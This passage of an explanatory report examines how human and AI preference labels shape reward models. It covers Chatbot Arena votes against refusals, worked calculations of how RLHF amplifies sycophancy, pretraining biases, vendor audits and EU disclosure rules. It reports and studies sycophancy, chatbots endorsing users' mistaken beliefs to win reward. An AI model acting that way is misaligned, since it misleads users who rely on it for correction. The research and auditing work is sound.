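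The strongest evidence that labels themselves shape a reward model comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors often chose an unsafe answer over a proper refusal. A reward model trained on their votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions right on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the test. The prompts, answers and starting model were the same, so the labels must have caused the change. But these labels came from visitors to a public website, not from a vendor's trained raters.

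The feature descriptions are less certain. The features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues report finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025), which summarises preference data as written principles. But Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble reproducing the features when they applied the approach to PRISM and Community Alignment, and many of the features they found were nearly identical. A firm should read the underlying pairs before acting on a description.

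### Sycophancy in the labels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs when it should correct or question them. Researchers have followed it further along the chain than any other shared bias. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount, Perez and colleagues documented the behaviour in 2022 and found that it tended to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues then studied human preference labels and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

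That result suggested that raters might be to blame, but there is nothing wrong with agreeing with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, on a seven-step scale. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time. The researchers then used the model to judge examples from three preference datasets.

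| | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead for agreeable answers, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Lead for agreeable answers, invalid moral claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

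Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, and say it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Ties make the preference look weaker than it is. Among pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, that answer won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These are raw shares, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were also longer or more useful.

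The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid facts, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on invalid moral claims. The researchers suggest that the two groups saw their role differently, and that Arena visitors chose what they personally liked while Community Alignment's raters thought more about values. This is plausible, but the prompts, answers and people also differed between the datasets.

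Another explanation is that people reward agreement with their own mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that labels will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Community Alignment doesn't fit this conjecture well, because its raters mostly judged answers to their own prompts yet showed the smallest preference for agreement. A firm could test the conjecture by having a second group, who didn't write the prompts, judge the same pairs.

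### When agreement earns a higher score

Shapira and colleagues also work out when a preference for agreement in the labels leads to a higher reward for it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider only pairs in which one answer accepts the belief and the other corrects it. In each pair, p is the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer, and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). If a Bradley-Terry model can match these shares exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward if and only if the average of the log-odds across pairs is positive.

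Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with a correction and still score lower on average, because a few near-unanimous rejections can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them each win 60% of the votes, and the tenth is so plainly dangerous that it wins 1%. The agreeing answers get 54% of all the votes, but their average log-odds against the correction are (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, so on average they score lower than the correction.

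To test public reward models, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a user's challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that disagreed, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the answers that disagreed scored higher on average for most prompts.

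This average predicted how sycophancy changed when the researchers generated several new answers and kept the highest-scoring one. With more candidates, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment tests the step from reward to behaviour, but the step from labels to reward rests on the researchers' proof, because they didn't train the reward models on labels with a known bias.

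### How training the policy enlarges a small lead

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that accepts the user's mistake. As with the ibuprofen answers, a reward model that matches this vote gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.405. If λ is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy is given by

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score/λ).

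The odds of agreement therefore change as follows:

new odds = starting odds × exp(0.405/λ) = starting odds × 1.5^(1/λ).

With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a policy that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 98% of the time. The table shows the result for other penalties and starting points.

| Agreement at the start | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
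| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

With a penalty of 1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. With weaker penalties, it gives the majority's choice almost every time. The leads in the three datasets would have very different effects. If a reward model matched the non-tied pairs in Anthropic's data, a penalty of 0.1 would raise the policy's chance of giving the more agreeable answer from 50% to 97%. For Community Alignment, the same penalty would raise it to 73%.

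Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates can have an equally strong effect. If the starting model writes agreeing answers and corrections equally often, all six of six candidates will be corrections one time in 64. If every agreeing answer also scores above every correction, a correction is chosen only in that case, so the chosen answer agrees 98% of the time. The result is the same even if the scores differ by only 0.01.

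These calculations assume that the reward model matches the vote exactly, that all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get the same lower score, and that training finds the ideal policy. The penalty of 0.1 is illustrative, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer divided every score by four before training, the policy would agree 73% of the time instead of 98%.

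In practice, a starting model that has learned the right answer may almost never endorse the mistake, so training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is small when the starting model nearly always responds the same way. Training may also stop long before it reaches the ideal policy. A reward model learns from a limited number of labels on many subjects, so it rarely matches any one vote exactly.

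Other qualities of the answers also affect how often the trained model agrees with the user. Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with the user and score 0.405, a quarter are plain corrections that score 0, and a quarter are well-explained corrections that score 0.6. The corrections average 0.3, so agreement has the higher average score. With λ = 1, agreement's share of answers rises slightly, from 50% to 52%. With λ = 0.1, it falls to 22%, because stronger optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement's share when its average score is lower, if a few agreeing answers score exceptionally well.

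A chatbot can be sycophantic without having learned it from raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose marking scheme emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the scheme played those values down. Placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

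### What the pretrained model contributes

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this with ten public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and independence than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships. In an earlier example, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, yet the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version variants of "Love".

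The researchers found the same contrast in the original language models, before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. During one run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through.

The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models shrank with more labels and became small at around 100,000 pairs. HelpSteer3, by comparison, had about 40,000. But 100,000 isn't a general threshold, because reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

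One-word answers are a narrow test, and the researchers didn't train chatbots against these reward models to see whether the difference carried over. If it does, the pretrained model could influence a chatbot at two points, because the policy formula multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. When a developer builds both the policy and the reward model on Llama, a bias inherited from Llama could raise both an answer's starting probability and its reward.

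A firm can separate the raters' contribution from the pretrained model's by varying them independently. It would have two groups of raters label the same pairs, then train reward models on each group's labels from each of two base models. Suppose the long ibuprofen answer leads the short one by these amounts:

| Base model | First group's labels | Second group's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.20 |
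| Gemma | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In this example, the raters matter more than the base model, since changing the raters moves the lead by 0.30 with either base, while changing the base moves it by 0.10 with either group of raters. If the raters' effect were large with Llama and close to zero with Gemma, the lean would depend on the combination of raters and base, and the firm couldn't assign it to one source. The firm should repeat each training run several times, because two runs on the same labels and base can differ by chance.

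Repeating the experiment with more labels could also help distinguish a lean inherited from the base model from one that the raters share. An inherited lean should tend to shrink as labels accumulate, while a shared one should remain. Christian and colleagues varied the base model and kept the labels fixed, and Movva and colleagues did the reverse. The preference for length that Verhoeven and colleagues found still needs both comparisons, because all of their reward models started from Llama.

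## Auditing the chain and choosing alternatives to it

A firm whose reward model favours long answers can trace this bias to a vendor, a guideline or a few raters only if it kept the right records. It has to ask for them in the contract, because it can rarely reconstruct them later. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets open to analysis often include timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but often lack logs of which tasks went to which rater.

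### What to record

The firm needs these details for every label, including the ones it later discards:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| A code for the rater, not a name | Shows whether a pattern comes from many people or a few |
| Vendor, and any agency or subcontractor | Allows comparison of pools, and reveals two vendors hiring from the same one |
| Guideline version | Separates labels made under different rules |
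| Time between opening the pair and choosing | Flags choices made too fast for reading |
| Which answer was on the left | Measures the pull of position |
| Models that wrote the answers | Separates a change in raters from a change in answers |
| Date, and the rater's previous few tasks | Helps to find drift and fatigue |
| The rater's original choice, before merging | Lets the firm combine the labels differently later |

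Recorded times can understate how long a labeller worked. Chris, a television writer who works through Mercor, told a reporter in an account published by 科技迷M that he switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions so that he would look faster. When he ran over the limit, he finished the job unpaid. A suspiciously quick label may therefore come from a careful person working unpaid. The firm should log the time on the labelling page itself and examine fast labels more closely rather than reject them for their speed.

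Before paying for any test, the firm can plot its labels by week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes around guideline updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. If the labels are stable after adjusting for prompt topic, model and guidelines, there is less reason to suspect the raters' working conditions. The firm can make this comparison easier by sending the same 200 pairs to new raters every month, though with so few labels it would reliably detect only shifts of 10 percentage points or more.

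### Three tests inside one vendor

Giving raters the same items twice shows how much disagreement comes from raters contradicting themselves. Suppose raters make the same choice on 80% of repeats, while two different raters agree on 73% of pairs. If everyone had the same settled preferences and made random slips equally often, two raters would also agree about 80% of the time. Lasting differences between people therefore account for only about 7 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement. The firm should look for confusing instructions or pairs that are too close to judge reliably, and buy more labels per pair if it needs a clear winner.

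If raters make the same choice 95% of the time when shown the same pair again, but agree with each other on only 73% of pairs, the firm should find out what divides them. More labels would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. The repeated pairs need to be well spaced, because raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

To test the effect of answer order, the firm shows each of 1,000 pairs to two raters, with the answers swapped for the second. Each answer is on the left exactly half the time, so raters who ignore position should pick the left one in about half of the 2,000 labels, and the figure would rarely fall outside 48–52% by chance. If they pick it 54% of the time, everyone may lean slightly to the left, or 8% of raters may always click left while the rest ignore position (0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54). The firm can use the rater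 codes to tell which, and can drop people who always click on one side.

If the vendor randomised the order in the main data, raters' bias towards the left-hand answer mostly adds random error. If the vendor always put the new model's answer on the left, that answer would win 54% of comparisons against an equally good one, a lead of ln(54/46), or about 0.16, in reward score. The firm would then need to have a sample relabelled with the order reversed, to see how many of its comparisons the new model still wins.

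A test of two guideline versions should give each rater only one version, because raters can't forget the version they read first. The number of raters therefore matters as well as the number of labels. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share a workplace also works for labels that share a rater. It divides the number of labels by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. If 20 raters each label 50 pairs under one version and ρ is 0.05, their 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the firm could reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more between versions. With 200 raters who label five pairs each, the threshold falls to about 5 points.

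If the versions produce the same labels, the firm can use the shorter one. Otherwise, someone at the firm has to read the pairs that the two groups labelled differently and decide which version gives the result the firm wanted. The firm should keep the two sets of labels separate until then.

### The same pairs at two vendors

For the vendor test, the firm sends the same 1,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer, to two vendors at the same time, with the same guidelines. It should present the pairs as ordinary work, because vendors that know about the test may assign their best people. At four minutes a label and $18 an hour, the raters' wages come to $2,400. Even if the vendors charged double that, the test would cost about 1% of the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes.

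Suppose the vendors choose the same answer on 750 pairs. On 150 pairs only vendor 1 chose the longer answer, and on 100 only vendor 2 did. The 750 pairs on which they agree can't show which vendor favours length more, so McNemar's test, a standard method for paired choices, uses only the other 250:

(150 − 100)² / (150 + 100) = 2,500 / 250 = 10.

If the vendors favoured longer answers equally, these 250 pairs would split like coin tosses, with about 125 going to each vendor and a standard deviation of 7.9. Vendor 1's 150 is 25 above that, or about 3.2 standard deviations, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 600. Vendor 1 chose the longer answer 5 percentage points more often, and the true gap is probably between 2 and 8 points.

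A difference of five percentage points between vendors' labels can matter. Suppose vendor 1's raters chose the longer answer 55% of the time and vendor 2's did so half the time. A reward model that matched vendor 1's labels would score longer answers about 0.20 higher, while one that matched vendor 2's would give them no advantage. With the penalty of 0.1 used in earlier examples, a policy that initially wrote long answers half the time would write them 88% of the time after training with vendor 1's reward model.

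If two raters at the same vendor agree on 73% of pairs, they would disagree on about 270 out of 1,000, so the 250 disagreements alone don't show that the vendors differ. Only an uneven split in the direction of the disagreements is evidence of a difference, and the firm still has to check which raters produced it. Suppose vendor 1 used ten raters with 100 pairs each, and one of them always chose the longer answer. If vendor 2's raters chose the longer answer on half of her pairs, she alone would produce 50 disagreements, all in the same direction. The other 200 could split evenly, in which case she would account for the entire apparent difference between vendors. McNemar's test can't detect this because it treats the pairs as independent, but the firm can find it by using the rater codes.

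The test also can't show which vendor is right. Vendor 1's raters may reward padding, or vendor 2's may be too rushed to read half a page. To find out, the firm could ask specialists to check a random 100 of the 250 disputed pairs without telling them which vendor chose what. Suppose 40 of those pairs turn on a checkable fact, as the ibuprofen pair does, and vendor 2 chose the accurate answer in 30 of them. The firm would then have good reason to send factual questions to vendor 2, or to ask vendor 1 to give its raters more time. The other 60 pairs are a matter of taste, so the firm has to decide whose taste it wants the data to reflect.

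The cause of a difference between vendors would still be uncertain, because they may also differ in recruitment, briefing, pay and time limits. Giving both guideline versions to raters at both vendors would help test the effect of briefing. If the difference disappears under the more detailed version, the vendors had probably filled in missing guidance in the shorter one differently. A finding of no difference also needs checking, because both vendors may have hired through the same agency.

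The firm could run Findeis's Inverse Constitutional AI separately on the two vendors' labels and compare the principles it produces, which can suggest what each vendor's raters rewarded. The firm should also evaluate its reward model on labels from the vendor that did not supply the training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters label both the training and test data, a bias they share will not show up as an error.

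### Doing without the vendor

A firm that hires its own raters, as xAI did, doesn't have to guess how a subcontractor recruited them or how much time it gave them. But it also has to do the vendor's other work, including finding raters and paying them when the new model is late. In-house teams are also likely to be smaller. At four minutes a label, 20 full-time raters would need ten weeks to label 40,000 pairs three times each. Each rater would supply 5% of the labels, so one person's habits would affect the data far more than in HelpSteer3, which had over 6,400 raters. Employees also work more closely with the designers, which helps if the firm wants raters to apply its own judgement but is a drawback if it wants independent evidence.

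Companies can collect labels from their products' users without recruiting labellers. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT gave him two answers to one question and asked which he preferred. He uses it to illustrate how noisy such data can be, because the two answers were so similar. Other products offer only a thumbs up or down, which rates a single answer and suits different training methods than a comparison does. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures and trains on the one the user selects.

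Nobody briefs these users or checks their work. The remaining intermediaries are the product staff, who decide which users see a comparison, which two answers appear and what the buttons say. Many users will ignore the question, so those who vote are self-selected. They also judge answers to their own prompts, which may encourage sycophancy. Votes cost little, but they are a poor guide to anything users can't see or don't want, such as the refusals that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted down. Votes suit questions on which the user is the authority, such as how long an answer about a sore back should be.

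### Doing without the human comparison

For some instructions, a program, rather than a rater, can label which answer is preferred. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter G. The developer has a model answer the prompt once with that condition and once without it, then records the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. Someone still has to decide which conditions are worth teaching.

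AI feedback applies much more widely. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback roughly matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. He sees two sources of judgement in the method, the designers and the model. The principles extend the designers' own views, and are often specific enough to convey more of those views than a broad instruction to human raters to avoid harm. The model interprets the principles using what it absorbed from its training text, which may reflect moral reasoning, common opinion or both.

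If the labelling model learned from human preferences, the raters, vendor and guidelines behind those preferences may all have shaped its labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias could pass from model to model in this way with no human rater involved in the later steps. Teams that use a public reward model to avoid collecting data, as Lambert says many newcomers do, are also relying on labels from somebody else's raters, usually without the records that an audit needs. Lambert adds that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known.

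Most of the audit also works when a model does the labelling. The firm can swap the order of the answers and compare two wordings of the principles, or two labelling models instead of two vendors. Repeated items are the exception, because a labelling model with randomness switched off should repeat its mistakes as reliably as its correct choices. A perfect consistency score would therefore be very weak evidence that its labels are correct.

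With an expert-written rubric, a specialist lists what a good answer to a question should contain and how many points each item is worth, and a model or a person marks answers against the list. According to 科技迷M, developers have paid billions of dollars for such criteria because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough for real work.

A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for warning that the drug can raise blood pressure, 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, 2 for a dosing schedule and 1 for advice about food. Answer A would win by 7 points to 3. If the specialist had given the warning 1 point and the schedule 5, answer B would have won by 6 to 3. The firm can find that mistake by reading the rubric, and a single correction applies to every answer to the question. It can't tell from a rater's label that she gave the schedule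 too much weight.

This clarity is expensive. The job advertisement that led Katya, the former content marketer, to Mercor offered copywriters $45 an hour or more, and each of her rubric tasks took several hours. At $45 an hour, four hours of work costs $180 in wages, as much as 150 ordinary labels at $1.20 each. An Advisor Perspectives headline puts the pay of some contractors who do this work at $1,000 an hour. A rubric can be used to judge any number of answers to its question, so it makes most sense where the developer will generate many answers.

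Rubrics also pass through more people than simple labels do. In 科技迷M's account, some workers wrote rubrics, some graded other people's rubrics, and others used rubrics to judge answers or write model ones. Many worked for the same vendors, under the same pressure. One retail expert had to invent tasks that would defeat a chatbot. When her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they couldn't answer it, and asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written. Her client had paid for an expert's judgment of what is difficult in retail, but part of that judgment came from chatbots. An audit of rubrics should therefore have two specialists independently write rubrics for the same question, then check whether both rubrics rank the same answers in the same order.

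### Letting the public write the rules

In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public writes the principles, and a model applies them. Coyne thinks this probably combines authority with evidence, because the model extends the group's judgement rather than the designers'. In its collective alignment work, OpenAI asks members of the public how its models should behave, compares their answers with its own written rules, and decides which differences to act on. By Coyne's criteria, the public therefore gives OpenAI evidence of what people want but has no authority over the company.

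Panels also rely on intermediaries, who recruit the members, frame the questions, merge overlapping proposals and turn the result into principles that a model can follow. If the public asks for "balanced" answers, the person who defines balance for the model may have more influence than anyone on the panel. A firm can test how much the drafting matters by having two teams write principles from the same public input and comparing the labels that a model produces under each draft.

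The makeup of the panel should depend on its purpose. Coyne distinguishes a representative group, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of experience. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would have no members in about 13% of random panels of 100 people (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). That may be acceptable in a vote on tone, but it would be a serious gap if the panel's job were to notice harms that mainly affect small groups. In that case, the firm should recruit extra members from those groups.

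### What developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including alignment. Companies must report AI feedback as synthetic data and name the general-purpose models that produced it, if those are on the market. Data that people labelled on commission goes under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough, so companies don't have to name the vendor that supplied the raters.

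OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) gives more detail about the models that generated training data than about the people who did. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. It says only that "OpenAI and our vendors create data" and that experienced professionals helped to represent real office work. It doesn't name the vendors or give the number of raters, their countries or their guidelines. OpenAI also says it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings, but doesn't say whether that includes their votes on answers.

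Anthropic is a little more specific about the type of work. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on data platforms who select preferred answers, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation as one of the company's data sources. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's EU summary for the same model a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because Anthropic did not list the models that generated its synthetic data. These grades mostly measure how well a company completed the Commission's form, which requires so little about raters that even a top grade would reveal little about them.

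Companies were slow to publish the training-data summaries the EU requires. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the EU could begin enforcing the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. California's own disclosure law requires a "high-level summary". According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic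 are broad and leave out details companies consider competitively sensitive.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The European Commission partly accepts that argument. It wrote the template to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Guidelines and prompts fit that description well, and publishing gold questions would ruin them as a test. Vendors also require secrecy from their workers. Under one Mercor agreement that 科技迷M describes, contractors may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its model. Their contracts also forbid them to name the client, even to colleagues.

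The Commission lists copyright and data protection first among its reasons for disclosure, which may explain why developers must give more detail about the websites they copied from than about the people they hired. Two of its other reasons apply directly to preference labels. Companies that build products on a model need to know how diverse its data is to guard against discrimination, and researchers need enough information to study the model's limits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that if working conditions change what raters reward, those conditions are a technical fact about the model as well as a labour issue.

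A developer could meet much of this need without publishing any prompts or guidelines. It could disclose the number of raters and their countries, the number of vendors, the share of labels that came from AI, the agreement between raters before filtering, and the rule for merging votes. NVIDIA published most of this for HelpSteer3, along with its vendors' names, although it was releasing a public dataset and had less to keep confidential. The EU's form already has a box for voluntary comments under "other sources", which OpenAI filled in with "N/A" in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.
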